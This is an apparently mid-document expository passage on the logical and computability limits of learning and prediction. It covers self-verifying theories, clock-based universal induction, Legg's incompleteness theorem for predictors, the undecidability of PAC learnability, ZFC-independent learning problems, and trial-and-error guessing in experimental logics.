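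Alexander took the other option and constructed a machine that knows exactly which program it is. For each number n, he takes the axioms of PA, the axioms for K without factivity, and the statement "what I know is exactly what program n lists", and he adds that the machine knows all of these. For any given n, a program can list the consequences of these axioms. By Kleene's theorem on programs that use their own code, there is therefore an n for which program n lists exactly the consequences of the axioms for n. If "I know φ" means that the axioms for this n imply φ, all of them are true. Everything the machine knows is then true, but the machine does not know that everything it knows is true.

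An ordinary sound theory is in much the same position, if we count its theorems as its knowledge. PA proves which program lists its theorems, and the theorems are true, but PA does not prove that they are. Carlson's result is more surprising and was much harder to prove. According to *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012), the difficulty came from letting the machine know its own truthfulness, and Carlson needed a detailed analysis of the ordinals to handle it.

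Alexander also describes infinite families of machines in which every machine knows the exact code of every other. Each machine can know that those before it in some ordering are truthful, just as T′ proves that Λ(T) always answers. This is possible when the ordering has no infinite descending chain. If the ordering has such a chain and the machines also know some basic facts about computable ordinals, no such family exists.

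### Theories that prove their own consistency

Gödel's second theorem applies only to theories with enough arithmetic. Dan Willard has looked for theories that have slightly less arithmetic than that and prove their own consistency. In *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (Willard, 2011), he calls a theory together with a method of proof "self-justifying" if the theory is consistent and proves that the method never derives a contradiction from the theory's axioms.

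These theories omit axioms stating that arithmetical operations always have a result. In PA, x + y and x × y exist for all numbers x and y. Willard's theories instead use relations such as "z is the sum of x and y", and may leave open whether such a z exists. According to *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems* (2013), many of these theories still prove every Π1 theorem of PA, once translated into the language of relations. The statements they lack are Π2, in particular statements that functions are total.

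How weak a theory must be to prove its own consistency depends on the method of proof. In an ordinary proof, each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines, and any line can serve as a lemma. Semantic tableaux, which don't use lemmas, prove a statement by showing that every attempt to make it false ends in a contradiction. Both methods prove the same theorems, but removing the lemmas from a proof can make it longer by a tower of exponentials. A theory that can't prove that functions growing this fast are defined for every input may therefore prove its own consistency for tableau proofs but not for ordinary ones.

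| Operations that the theory proves total | Can it prove its own consistency? |
|---|---|
| none, not even adding 1 | yes for some theories, even for ordinary proofs |
| adding 1 | no natural theory can for ordinary proofs |
| addition | yes for some theories, for semantic tableaux |
| addition and multiplication | most theories can't, even for semantic tableaux |

These theories don't give us a self-verifying learner worth having. If one of them proves addition total and its other axioms are all Π1, then every function it proves total stays below some fixed multiple of n + 1, because these axioms don't require any numbers beyond those that repeated addition can reach. The generator-predictor theorem then guarantees success only for programs that write bits at a steady minimum rate. The theory still can't prove its own guard function g total, because it can add 1 to g and repeat the argument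 from the beginning of this section.

A theory that does not prove that every number has a successor escapes this argument, since it can't infer that g + 1 is total from the fact that g is total. But if all its axioms are Π1, every function it proves total exceeds n for only finitely many n. A program needs at least n steps to write n bits, so the guarantee covers only programs that, from some point on, write a new bit at every step.

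## Does the limit remain if the learner can observe time?

All the learners so far read the bits of a sequence in order but have no record of when each bit arrived. The source pauses while the learner computes, and vice versa. Zimmermann and Cremers attribute the incomputability of Solomonoff's method to this arrangement, because it prevents the learner from knowing how much time the source spent on each bit.

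Suppose the data begin with 10110, and the learner is testing the program q₃ from earlier sections, which writes 1011 and then runs forever. If the learner knew that the source had needed 1,000 steps to write these five bits, it could run q₃ for 1,000 steps, find no fifth bit and reject q₃ as the source. If it doesn't know the number of steps, it can't rule out that the source took a billion steps and that q₃ is about to write its fifth bit, so it can only suspend q₃.

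### Sequences written at a steady rate

Zimmermann and Cremers call a sequence synchronous if, for some constant c, some program writes its first n bits in at most c × n steps for every n. A single bit may take many steps, since the definition limits only the average number of steps per bit.

For example, the sequence with a 1 at each square position (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) and 0 elsewhere is synchronous, although it never becomes periodic. A program can generate it by keeping a row of marks on its work tape. It writes a 1, adds two marks, moves along the row writing a 0 for each mark, and repeats. Each bit takes only a few steps.

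The function n² is at least c × n from the cth bit on, so a single proof that n² is total covers every synchronous sequence, whatever its constant c. By the generator-predictor theorem, Λ(T) learns all of these sequences if T proves that n² is total. The weak theory RCA₀ proves this, so Λ(RCA₀) learns every synchronous sequence.

For these sequences, the learner doesn't need a theorem-prover. We can replace the guard function, which sets the learner's time limit, with n², and the proof of the theorem still works. Every step of this simpler learner has a definite time limit, so RCA₀ can also prove that it always answers, whereas no theory can prove this about the learner built on that theory's own totality proofs.

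Not every computable sequence is synchronous, however. Putnam's construction gives a computable sequence that Λ(RCA₀) fails to learn, and this sequence can't be synchronous.

### Adding clock signals

A learner with a clock can turn any computable sequence into a synchronous one. It divides time into equal intervals by counting its own steps. For each interval, it records 10 if a 0 arrived, 11 if a 1 arrived, and 00, a clock signal, if nothing arrived. If the source writes 101, with three empty intervals before the second bit and one before the third, the learner records 11 00 00 00 10 00 11.

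| Interval | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit from the source | 1 | – | – | – | 0 | – | 1 |
| Learner's record | 11 | 00 | 00 | 00 | 10 | 00 | 11 |

The learner now has to predict the sequence 11000000100011…, and deleting the clock signals gives back the original bits.

Suppose the source runs a program p for 1,000 steps in each interval and writes at most one bit in that time. Another program can simulate p for 1,000 steps, write the right pair of bits, and continue. The new sequence is synchronous because the time this program needs for each pair does not depend on how long p takes to write its next bit. Simulating p on a different machine may add a logarithmic factor, but n² also eventually exceeds c × n × log n for every c.

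Zimmermann and Cremers conclude that effective universal induction is possible for a learner with an internal clock. In their 2021 chapter, they state as a theorem that if the time scales of the source and the learner are coupled, a computable learner can learn every computable sequence in this form.

The clock removes the need to know which programs are total. If q₃ writes one bit in each of the first four intervals and then gets stuck, its record is 11 10 11 11, followed by 00 forever, which is still an infinite computable sequence. Given the number of steps per interval, one total program can compute any bit of any program's record. The records therefore form a uniformly computable family, and learning by enumeration works on them.

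The theorem assumes that the source does not keep speeding up relative to the learner. Zimmermann and Cremers exclude a "malicious" environment that keeps slowing the learner down. If the learner slows down, the source completes more steps in each interval, and its record may no longer be synchronous. The original theorem may still guarantee that the record is learned. For example, if the source completes 2ᵐ steps in interval m, the first m intervals contain fewer than 2^(m+1) steps, a function that RCA₀ proves total, so Λ(RCA₀) learns the record. But if the number of steps per interval outgrows every function that T proves total, the theorem may give no guarantee for Λ(T).

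### What the learner still cannot predict

The learner predicts what will happen in the next interval, not the next data bit, which may be many intervals away. Even after finding the right program, the learner may be unable to determine whether another data bit will ever come. If the source is q₃, the learner eventually predicts every clock signal correctly, but no general method can establish that a program is stuck.

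A version of Putnam's argument also shows that a clock is not enough for predicting the next data bit. Suppose a computable learner guesses each data bit as soon as the previous one arrives, using the whole timed record so far. Kleene's theorem on programs that use their own code lets us write a source that works out when its earlier bits arrived. The source runs the learner on this timed record and writes the opposite of the learner's guess. If the learner always answers, the source always writes another bit, and the learner is wrong every time.

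This source can't do the same to a learner that predicts every interval. While the source simulates the learner to compute one guess, clock signals keep arriving, and the learner makes a new prediction after each one. To contradict the prediction for an interval, the source would have to finish the simulation before that interval ends, but it has only 1,000 steps per interval, and the learner needs more and more steps for each prediction.

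### A learner that falls behind

The theorem is therefore compatible with Putnam's argument only because the learner is slower than its environment. Suppose a learner worked at a steady rate, making its first n guesses in at most c × n steps. A program that ran this learner and wrote the opposite of each guess would also work at a steady rate. Its sequence would be synchronous on a suitable universal machine, and the learner would fail on it. So no learner that works at a steady rate can learn every synchronous sequence.

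The delay can last decades. With a time limit of n², a learner that has read 50 bits of its record may have to run about 2⁵⁰ programs for 2,500 steps each. At a billion steps per second, this takes about 90 years. If each interval lasts one second, the 50 bits cover 25 seconds, and the prediction for the 26th second arrives about 90 years late.

A learner can reduce the delay by adding new programs to its search more slowly. Its total running time can then be only slightly more than proportional to n, but the learner may need an enormous number of intervals to reach the right program.

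This fits badly with Zimmermann and Cremers' reason for studying synchronous sequences, that in real life neither the environment nor the learner stops while the other is busy. If neither stops, the learner falls further and further behind. It can predict in time only if the environment waits for it, as in the original arrangement. The definition of a synchronous sequence limits the time the source needs for each bit, but not the time the learner needs.

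In their 2021 chapter, Zimmermann and Cremers call such late predictions the "postdiction problem" and conclude that the theorem has no immediate practical implications. They also point out that the source may not be computable. For example, a machine that follows simple rules but reads from an infinite tape of random bits can produce a sequence that no program can generate.

Putnam's argument applies again if the agent and the environment both have limited speed. *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework* models them as Moore machines, devices whose output at each step depends only on their current state. Suppose the agent's output is its prediction of what the environment outputs at the same step. We can then build an environment that contains a copy of the agent and always outputs the opposite. The copy changes state at the same time as the agent, so the environment can respond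 without delay. The framework evaluates agents relative to a chosen family of agents and environments, so an agent need not succeed in every environment.

### Learning from running times

A learner can also use time without having to predict it. Papazov and Flammarion study a learner that receives input-output pairs of an unknown function f, one at a time and in any order, and has to identify f in the limit. No learner can do this for every total computable function from inputs and outputs alone.

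Papazov and Flammarion show that learning becomes possible if the learner also gets a rough upper bound on the time each computation took. The bound only has to be correct up to some constant factor, which the learner doesn't need to know. In their example, a robot at a terminal enters an input and uses its own clock to measure the seconds until the answer appears.

The learner keeps a counter C. For each pair it has received, it multiplies the measured time by C and runs the first C programs on the input for that many steps. Suppose the learner enters 12 and receives 144 after 3 seconds. If C is 500, it runs each of the first 500 programs on 12 for 1,500 steps and rejects those that have not output 144 by then. The learner proposes the first program that passes this test on all the data so far. If none passes, it increases C and tries again.

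Some correct program always passes once C is large enough, so C eventually stops increasing. From then on, the learner chooses from a fixed, finite list of programs. It discards each program that is wrong or too slow when it reaches an input on which that program fails, so it eventually settles on a program that is right for every input.

The method even works for programs that loop on some inputs, as long as the learner receives only inputs that have an answer. It needs no further assumptions for Turing machines, but for other devices, Papazov and Flammarion assume that a Turing machine can simulate them with at most a computable slowdown.

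This learner gets the time limit for each input along with the answer, so it can test its hypotheses on past data without getting stuck. It has no time limit for a new input, so if its current hypothesis loops on that input, it may wait forever for a prediction. The result therefore does not give a total predictor for all computable functions.

Both this method and the clock method assume a limit on how many steps the source completes per unit of time. But the clock method also requires the exact pattern of clock signals to be computable, because the learner has to predict the clock signals as well. If random delays keep moving data bits into later intervals, there may be no program that writes the record. Random delays matter much less for the robot, because a computation that takes longer than usual only raises its limit.

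Papazov and Flammarion show that a learner can learn f from inputs and outputs alone, without observing time, if it knows in advance a suitable family of time limits, such as n, n², n³ and so on for inputs of length n. One of these limits must be sufficient for f up to a constant factor, but the learner doesn't need to know which one. A single learner can therefore learn all functions that programs can compute in polynomial time. The same is true for exponential time.

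### Watching each step

Papazov and Flammarion also consider a learner that can watch a Turing machine work. At each step, the learner sees which symbol the machine reads, which symbol it writes and how it moves on its tape, but not the machine's internal state. They compare this learner to a student who watches a teacher at a blackboard but cannot see what goes on in the teacher's brain.

This removes the problem of programs that get stuck. A Turing machine's control unit, the part that chooses its next action, has finitely many states and responds to each symbol in one step. A program can list all such control units. The learner gives each one the symbols that the observed machine read and checks whether it responds with the same actions. This check always ends, so the learner can use enumeration to find a control unit that behaves correctly on all the inputs it may receive.

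Even with such detailed observations, there is no general computable limit on how much data the learner needs. A characteristic set for a machine is a finite set of examples that is enough for the learner to find a correct hypothesis and keep it whatever further examples arrive. Papazov and Flammarion prove that no learner has characteristic sets whose total length is bounded by a computable function of the machine, even for machines whose running time is proportional to the length of their input.

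Their proof uses two machines that both run some program p on a fixed input w, for as many steps as their own input has symbols. If p halts within that time, one machine outputs 1 and the other outputs 0. Otherwise, both stop in the same way. If p never halts on w, the machines are indistinguishable. If it does halt, the characteristic sets of the two machines must contain an example that distinguishes them. If p halts after exactly a trillion steps, for instance, that example must have at least a trillion symbols. A computable limit on the length of these examples would therefore let us decide whether p halts on w, which is impossible in general.

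## Can it always be proved that something is learnable?

The theory T can't prove that the learner built on T's own totality proofs always answers, but a slightly stronger theory can. Some other facts about learning are harder to prove, because a predictor may have to be more complex than the theory, the question may contain a halting problem, or the answer may depend on how many real numbers there are.

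### Predictors for all simple sequences

By Putnam's argument, no total predictor learns every computable sequence. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, therefore fixes a number n and looks for a total predictor that learns every sequence of complexity at most n. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that writes it.

Such a predictor exists for every n. The only information it requires is h, the number of programs of length at most n that write infinite sequences. After reading k bits, it runs all programs of length at most n in parallel until h of them have written k + 1 bits. This always happens, because h of the programs write for ever. The predictor then takes the alphabetically first of these programs whose first k bits match the data, and guesses that program's next bit. If none matches, it guesses 0.

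At first, some of the h fastest programs may get stuck later. But there are only finitely many programs of length at most n, and each one that gets stuck writes only finitely many bits. From some point on, the predictor therefore uses exactly the programs that write for ever. After enough data, only those that write the true sequence still match, so all further guesses are right.

The number h has to be exactly right. If the predictor uses a larger number, it eventually waits forever, and if it uses a smaller one, it may stop waiting before a slow but correct program has written its next bit.

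There are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs of length at most n, so h has at most n + 1 binary digits. For n = 1,000, storing h takes about 1,020 bits, including some to mark where the number ends. The rest of the predictor is a fixed amount of code.

Legg proves that a much shorter predictor can't learn the same sequences. Suppose p learns every sequence of complexity at most n. Putnam's construction turns p into a program for a sequence on which p is always wrong, and this program is only some fixed number c of bits longer than p. Since p doesn't learn this sequence, the sequence has complexity above n, so p must be longer than n − c bits. It follows that no program can compute h from n, because the predictor would then need to store only n, which takes about log₂ n bits.

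A short predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. The predictor that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that starts with a million random bits and continues with zeros. The bound applies only to predictors that learn every sequence up to a given complexity.

This limit also applies to Λ(T). The program for Λ(T) consists of fixed code and a description of T, so Λ(T) can learn all sequences of complexity up to n only if the description of T has at least about n bits. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, proves far more functions total than PA does, but it also has a short description. Λ(ZFC) therefore fails to learn some sequence that a fairly short program generates.

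### Why the strongest predictors have no proofs

Legg's incompleteness theorem is that for every theory T, there is a number m such that, for any n above m, T cannot prove that any specific predictor learns every sequence of complexity at most n. Its proof resembles that of Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

For large n, the formal system T cannot prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity at most n. To show this, we write a program that searches the theorems of T for one stating that some predictor p learns all these sequences, and outputs p if it finds one. The program consists of a description of T, some fixed code and the number n, and only n varies, taking little more than log₂ n bits. If the search succeeded, the program would be a description of p. But any description of p must have more than n − c bits, where c is a constant,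 and for large n the program is shorter than that, so the search cannot succeed.

Suppose the description of T, the fixed code and the extra c bits come to 900 bits. Encoding n = 1,000 takes fewer than 20 more, so the total is below 920 bits. But a predictor that learns all these sequences would need more than 1,000 bits. Legg estimates that m is on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of theory and programming language.

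Legg states the theorem for consistent theories, but his proof assumes that what T proves about p is true. If T contains PA, consistency is enough. If the search found p, T would prove that the search outputs p, since this is a finite computation. T would also prove that Putnam's construction gives a short program for a sequence that p does not learn. T would then refute the statement it had proved about p, so T would be inconsistent.

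The theorem doesn't rule out strong predictors, or listing programs that include one. If we try every possible value of h in the predictor above, we get 2^(n+1) programs, and PA proves that at least one of them learns every sequence of complexity at most n. But T can't prove of any particular program that it does. Someone who guessed h correctly would have a working predictor without a proof that it works, but the chance of guessing h is only 1 in 2^(n+1).

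Legg concludes that it is "impossible to find any of these algorithms using mathematics" and that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. This goes further than the theorem, which only applies to a theory fixed in advance. A theory with an additional true axiom about p can prove that p succeeds, though the axiom has to contain about as much information as p. Experiments can't prove that p succeeds, because any finite number of correct guesses is compatible with infinitely many later mistakes.

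The trouble comes only from sequences that take extremely long to compute. Legg describes one short predictor that learns every sequence, however complex, whose first n bits some program writes in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for all large n. Like the learner with the time limit n² in the previous section, this predictor uses a fixed function as its limit, and PA can prove that it succeeds. We could replace 2ⁿ with any faster-growing function that PA proves total.

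Some slow sequences are hard to learn even individually. Legg proves that, for every n, there is a sequence of complexity not much above n that no predictor shorter than n bits learns. He combines all the shorter predictors into one, which always follows the predictor with the fewest mistakes so far, and applies Putnam's construction to the combination. Whenever the combination guesses wrong, the predictor it followed has also made a mistake. If one of the predictors made only finitely many mistakes, the combination would eventually stop following those with more, and its mistakes would end. But Putnam's construction ensures that they never end, so every one of these predictors makes infinitely many mistakes on the sequence.

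### Classes whose learnability nobody can decide

Legg's theorem is about whether a particular predictor succeeds. Caro (2021), in *Undecidability of Learnability*, asks whether we can determine that a class of functions is learnable at all. He mainly studies probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in which the data are random examples instead of the successive bits of a sequence.

Each function in the class labels every natural number 0 or 1. The learner sees labeled numbers drawn at random from an unknown distribution and outputs a function that should label most new numbers correctly. The class is PAC learnable if, for any margin of error and level of confidence, there is a number of examples, the same for every distribution, that is enough to do nearly as well as the best function in the class.

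For the classes of functions Caro considers, a standard theorem says that a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that the functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, the functions that are 0 below some number k and 1 from k on have VC dimension 1. They can give any single number either label, but they can never label the smaller of two numbers 1 and the larger 0. If a class can label arbitrarily large sets of points in every way, its VC dimension is infinite.

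Caro builds a class from any program M that takes no input. For each finite string of bits, the class contains a function that labels the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on with those bits and every later number with 0. However, if M halts within n steps, every function must label n with 0. If M halts after exactly 3 steps, the functions can differ only on 0, 1 and 2, so there are eight functions and the VC dimension is 3. If M never halts, this condition never applies and the VC dimension is infinite. The class is therefore PAC learnable if and only if M halts.

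Every function in the class is easy to compute, because we only need to run M for n steps to find the label of n. We can also mechanically turn M into a program for the class. An algorithm that could decide from such programs whether a class is PAC learnable would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

Caro leaves open whether finite VC dimension remains undecidable if the algorithm only has to handle infinite classes. It does, because we can add to each of his classes all the functions that assign the label 1 to exactly one number. The class is then always infinite, but its VC dimension is still finite only if M halts.

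The question is harder than the halting problem. Caro cites a 1999 result by Schaefer which implies that deciding whether a computable class has finite VC dimension is exactly as hard as deciding whether a program fails to halt on some input. One direction needs only a small change to Caro's construction. Given a program p, we run it on 0, 1, 2 and so on in parallel. At each step n, we count how many inputs in a row, starting from 0, p has finished, and we let the functions differ on n only if this count goes up at that step. If p halts on every input, the count goes up infinitely often and the VC dimension is infinite. If p never halts on some input, the count stops there and the VC dimension is finite. The class is therefore learnable if and only if p fails to halt on some input.

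To show that learnability can be unprovable, Caro builds a similar class from a theory T. We number all pairs of theorems of T, and let the functions differ on n only if one theorem in the n-th pair is the negation of the other. If T is consistent, there are no such pairs, so the class contains only the function that is always 0. If T is inconsistent, it proves everything, so there are infinitely many such pairs and the VC dimension is infinite. Proving that the class is learnable therefore amounts to proving that T is consistent, which a consistent T can't do, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If T is 1-consistent, it can't prove that the class is unlearnable either.

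This unprovability comes from how the class is described, as with the program z from the first section. T easily proves that a class containing only the zero function is learnable, but it cannot prove that Caro's description defines this class. Adding the axiom "T is consistent" settles the question for this class.

Caro's results also depend on how much we require of the learner. If it reads the labels of 0, 1, 2 and so on in order and only has to be right from some point on, it can succeed by always guessing 0, because every function in these classes is eventually 0. This works whether or not M halts or T is consistent. PAC learning is harder because the number of examples has to be fixed in advance for the whole class. Caro leaves open what happens if that number may depend on the function being learned.

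He obtains the same results for online learning and for teaching. In his version of online learning, an adversary chooses which numbers to ask about and need not commit to one function. The labels revealed so far must always fit some function in the class, but the full infinite sequence of labels need not fit any. If M never halts, the adversary can contradict every guess forever.

A helpful teacher chooses examples that fit only one function in the class. Caro uses the emerald family from the first section, which consists of the step functions and the zero function. He defines a function that is 0 at n if the first n theorems of T contain no contradiction, and 1 otherwise. If T is inconsistent, the last 0 and the first 1 are enough to identify this function. If T is consistent, the function is the zero function, and no finite set of examples is enough, because a function with a later step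 always fits them too. A consistent T therefore can't prove that teaching this function with finitely many examples is impossible.

### Learning and the size of the continuum

*A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms* (Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues, 2017) describes a learning problem that involves no computation. An unknown probability distribution is concentrated on countably many points between 0 and 1. The learner sees some points drawn from it and must name a finite set that contains most of the probability, say at least 2/3 of it in at least 2/3 of all cases. The number of observations must again be fixed in advance for all distributions.

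Naming just the observed points isn't enough, because the probability may be spread over millions of others. If the points were natural numbers, the learner could name all numbers up to the largest one observed. After m observations, the probability that the next number is larger than all of them is at most 1/(m + 1). With 8 observations, the set misses at most 1/9 of the probability on average. It therefore misses more than 1/3 of the probability in at most 1/3 of cases.

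This works because the largest number in a finite sample is enough to reconstruct a finite set containing the whole sample. For larger domains, we need more points. Set theorists write ℵ₀ for the size of the natural numbers, ℵ₁ for the next larger size, and so on. The smallest size above all of these is ℵ_ω.

If a domain has size ℵ₁, we can order its points so that only countably many come before any given point. For each point, we can then make a numbered list of the points before it. Let x be the last point of a finite sample in this order, so that all the other sample points are on the list for x, and let y be the one with the highest number. Then x and its list up to y form a finite set containing the whole sample, so two points are enough to determine such a set. We don't know in advance which two points these will be, so the learner uses every pair in its sample and combines the results.

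In general, if k points are enough, the set misses at most k/(m + 1) of the probability on average after m observations. This is because, if one extra point is drawn, some k of the m + 1 points reconstruct a set containing all of them, and the learner can miss the extra point only if it is one of those k.

| Size of the domain | Points needed for reconstruction | Observations that are enough |
|---|---|---|
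| ℵ₀ | 1 | 8 |
| ℵ₁ | 2 | 17 |
| ℵ₂ | 3 | 26 |
| ℵ_ω or larger | no fixed number | no fixed number |

Ben-David and colleagues prove that this reconstruction is also necessary for learning, so the problem is solvable for points between 0 and 1 if and only if the set of real numbers is smaller than ℵ_ω. ZFC does not settle whether it is. The continuum hypothesis says that the real numbers have size ℵ₁, and Gödel showed that ZFC can't refute it if ZFC is consistent. Paul Cohen's method of forcing, which extends a model of set theory by adding new sets, gives models with more than ℵ_ω real numbers. No number of observations is enough in these models, although 17 are enough in some others.

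Here a learner is any function from samples to finite sets, whether or not a program can compute it. Even if the continuum hypothesis is true, nobody can run the learner for 17 observations, because it needs an arrangement of the real numbers that the axiom of choice implies exists but does not specify. If we round all the data to finitely many decimal places, the domain becomes countable and the simple method with 8 observations works.

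*Learnability can be undecidable* (2019), the journal paper that reports the result, accepts that the case may not arise in practice. It presents the result as a warning that a standard definition of learnability can depend on the set theory behind it. The commentary *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms* (2019) finds the result less disheartening than it first appears and notes that the VC dimension still characterises PAC learning.

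### When a learner needs randomness

Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026) find the same kind of independence in a problem closer to ordinary classification (*Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*). The learner sees only points that belong to an unknown target set (positive examples). It must choose a set from the same class as the target, and points it wrongly includes also count as errors.

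Their class uses an infinite set A and a list of additional points b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, called markers. It contains every set with exactly one point, and every set consisting of all of A plus one marker. Its VC dimension is 2. For a point a in A and the marker b₁, the class has a set that contains both, one that contains only a of the two, one that contains only b₁, and one that contains neither. The class can't pick out every subset of any three points, because no set in it contains two markers, and every set in it with more than one point contains all of A.

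If the sample contains many different points of A and no marker, the target must be A plus some marker, but the data don't show which one. If the learner chooses a set with one point, it misses most of the target. If it chooses A plus b₇, it may be wrong about b₇, and half of all future points may be b₇. A randomised learner can choose among the first 100 markers at random, so it includes any particular wrong marker with probability at most 1/100. ZFC proves that a randomised learner succeeds on this class.

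A deterministic learner has to get this variety from the sample, and it doesn't see the order of the observations. If A is no larger than the set of real numbers, we can assign a different real number to each point of A. The learner finds a rational number that splits the sample into two sizeable parts and counts the observations below it. The rational number and the count determine which marker it chooses. Since the count varies from sample to sample, the learner rarely chooses any particular wrong marker. With a million observations, the probability of choosing a given wrong marker is at most 2%.

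If A is large enough, every deterministic learner fails. The proof uses the Erdős–Rado theorem, an infinite version of Ramsey's theorem about colourings. The paper says the language model GPT-6-Pro suggested using it. For a fixed number of observations, the proof colours each sample of that many different points by the marker the learner chooses, with one more colour for samples where the learner chooses a set containing a single point. If A is large enough, it has an infinite subset on which all samples have the same colour. If the learner always chooses b₇ there, the proof takes A plus b₈ as the target and gives b₇ half of the probability. If the learner always chooses a single point, the proof spreads the probability over many points. Either way, the learner has an error of at least 1/2 in at least 3/4 of cases.

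"Large enough" means at least ℶ_ω. The set of real numbers, the set of all sets of real numbers, the set of all sets of those, and so on are each larger than the last, and ℶ_ω is the smallest size above all of them. The independence proof uses a set A of size ℵ_ω. In some models of ZFC, ℵ_ω equals ℶ_ω, so no deterministic learner succeeds. Forcing can extend such a model by adding more than ℵ_ω new real numbers without adding any points to A. A is then smaller than the set of real numbers, so a deterministic learner exists. In the 2017 problem, by contrast, adding real numbers makes learning impossible.

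The points and the sets in the class are the same in both models. The paper uses this to show that no dimension can characterise deterministic learnability in this problem if, as with the VC dimension, finitely many points and sets can confirm any lower bound on it.

On every domain smaller than ℵ_ω, including every countable one, ZFC does prove a characterisation. A class is deterministically learnable if and only if it meets three conditions:

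- It has finite VC dimension.
- For any sample that fits some set in the class, there is a list of sets in the class that contain the sample, such that any point the sample doesn't force the learner to include appears in only a small fraction of them. How long the list must be depends only on how small the fraction has to be.
- For each point that belongs to some set in the class, the points common to all sets containing it form a set in the class.

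On a countable domain, the size of the continuum does not affect which classes are learnable. But it may still be impossible to determine whether a particular class meets the conditions for learnability, since no algorithm can decide whether a computable class has finite VC dimension.

Prediction of bit sequences is even less affected by such questions about infinite sizes. That a given program is total, or that it learns a given computable sequence, is a statement about natural numbers. Forcing doesn't change the natural numbers, so it can't change whether such a statement is true. If ZFC is 1-consistent, it still can't prove that Λ(ZFC) always answers, but this doesn't depend on how many real numbers there are.

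## Can a learner settle on truths that its theory cannot prove?

If T is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, but a simple program can guess this correctly and never revise the guess. The program starts with the guess "T is consistent" and lists the theorems of T. If 0 = 1 ever appears, it switches to "T is inconsistent" and keeps that guess. Godziszewski uses this procedure in *Experimental Logic as a Model of Developement of Mathematical Knowledge* to introduce learning by trial and error.

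As in the emerald example, the guesses are right from some point on, whether the search goes on for ever or finds a contradiction. T can prove this, but it can't prove which guess is the last one, and the program never determines that either.

The same method works for every Π1 statement. The program guesses that the statement is true until it finds a counterexample. So at any moment it also accepts infinitely many false Π1 statements whose counterexamples it hasn't reached yet. There is no computable limit on how long it can keep accepting a false statement, since "program p never halts" is a Π1 statement and we could use such a limit to solve the halting problem.

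### What trial and error can settle

Gold and Putnam both published papers in 1965 on questions that a program can settle by trial and error, changing its answer only finitely many times. Joseph Shoenfield's limit lemma applies to any set A of numbers or coded sentences. A single program can settle every question "is x in A?" in this way if and only if "x is in A" and "x is not in A" are both Σ2 statements. A Σ2 statement has the form "there is an a such that, for all b, a checkable fact holds", and its negation is a Π2 statement.

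One direction is immediate. If the program's answers for x are eventually right, then x is in A exactly if there is a time after which the program always answers "yes", and outside A exactly if there is a time after which it always answers "no". Both conditions are Σ2.

For the other direction, the program tries a = 0, 1, 2 and so on as witnesses for each of the two statements. It checks each candidate against more and more values of b, and answers according to the smallest candidate that has not failed yet. The true statement has a smallest witness, which never fails. All smaller candidates for that statement eventually fail, and so do all candidates for the false one, so the program settles on the true statement.

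No program can settle all Π2 statements in this way, or even all statements of the form "program e is total". Suppose a guesser eventually settled on the right answer to "is e total?" for every program e. Kleene's theorem on programs that use their own code lets us write an e that, on input x, runs the guesser on e and halts as soon as the guesser outputs "not total" at some time later than x. If the guesser settles on "not total", it is wrong, because e halts on every input. If it settles on "total", it is also wrong, because e runs forever on all large inputs.

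A program can still settle on the right answer when p is not total. It waits for p to halt on 0, then on 1, then on 2, and so on, answering "total" each time p halts and "not total" while it waits. If p never halts on some input, the program stays at "not total" once it reaches that input. If p is total, the program answers "total" infinitely often but may never settle on it. Kelly and Schulte (1995), in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*, credit the general scheme to Gold and Putnam.

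| Form | Example | Does PA prove every true one? | Does PA refute every false one? | Can one guesser settle them all? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Σ1 | p halts on 0 | yes | no | yes |
| Π1 | T is consistent | no | yes | yes |
| Σ2 | p is not total | no | no | no, but it can settle on "true" for exactly the true ones |
| Π2 | p is total | no | no | no, but it can settle on "false" for exactly the false ones |

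The last column is about one guesser for all statements of a given form. For any single statement, however hard, either the program that always answers "true" or the one that always answers "false" is right from the start, though we may not know which.

### Theories that withdraw theorems

A guesser that accepts Π1 statements until it finds counterexamples behaves like a theory that sometimes withdraws its theorems. In 1975 Robert Jeroslow defined a general class of such theories, which he called experimental logics. An experimental logic is a computable rule that determines whether an object counts as a justification for a formula at a given time. A formula is a theorem if it has a justification at infinitely many times, though the justification may change. The logic is convergent if every theorem has a justification that counts at all times from some point on.

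By the limit lemma, the sets of theorems of convergent experimental logics are exactly the sets that a guesser can settle by trial and error. One of these is the set of all true Π1 statements, not all of which can be proved by any one consistent theory with an ordinary list of axioms.

Incompleteness returns as soon as we also want to draw conclusions from these statements. Jeroslow proved that if a convergent experimental logic is consistent, includes the theorems of PA and is closed under logical deduction, it misses some true Π1 statement. A shortened form of the proof that Godziszewski gives goes as follows. Let H be such a logic, and suppose that it did prove every true Π1 statement. As in Gödel's proof, there is a sentence G for which PA proves "G is true if and only if H eventually stops accepting G for good". There are two cases:

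- If G is a theorem of H, there is a time t after which H always accepts it with the same justification. For this particular t, that is a true Π1 statement, so H proves it. H can then deduce that G is false, and H is inconsistent.
- If G is not a theorem of H, there is a time t after which H never accepts it. This is also a true Π1 statement, so H proves it and can deduce G. But then G is a theorem after all.

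Deduction causes trouble when, for example, p is total but takes a long time on each input. The guesser at first accepts "p never halts on 0", which implies that p is not total. When p halts on 0, the guesser withdraws this statement, but it still accepts "p never halts on 1", which also implies that p is not total. Each of these statements eventually settles, but the guesser always has another apparent proof that p is not total.

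Godziszewski sharpens Jeroslow's result by adding to PA only the Π1 statements that PA neither proves nor refutes. These are all true, because any counterexample to a false Π1 statement yields a refutation in PA. Together with PA, they have the same consequences as all true Π1 statements, so no guesser can settle the set of these consequences.

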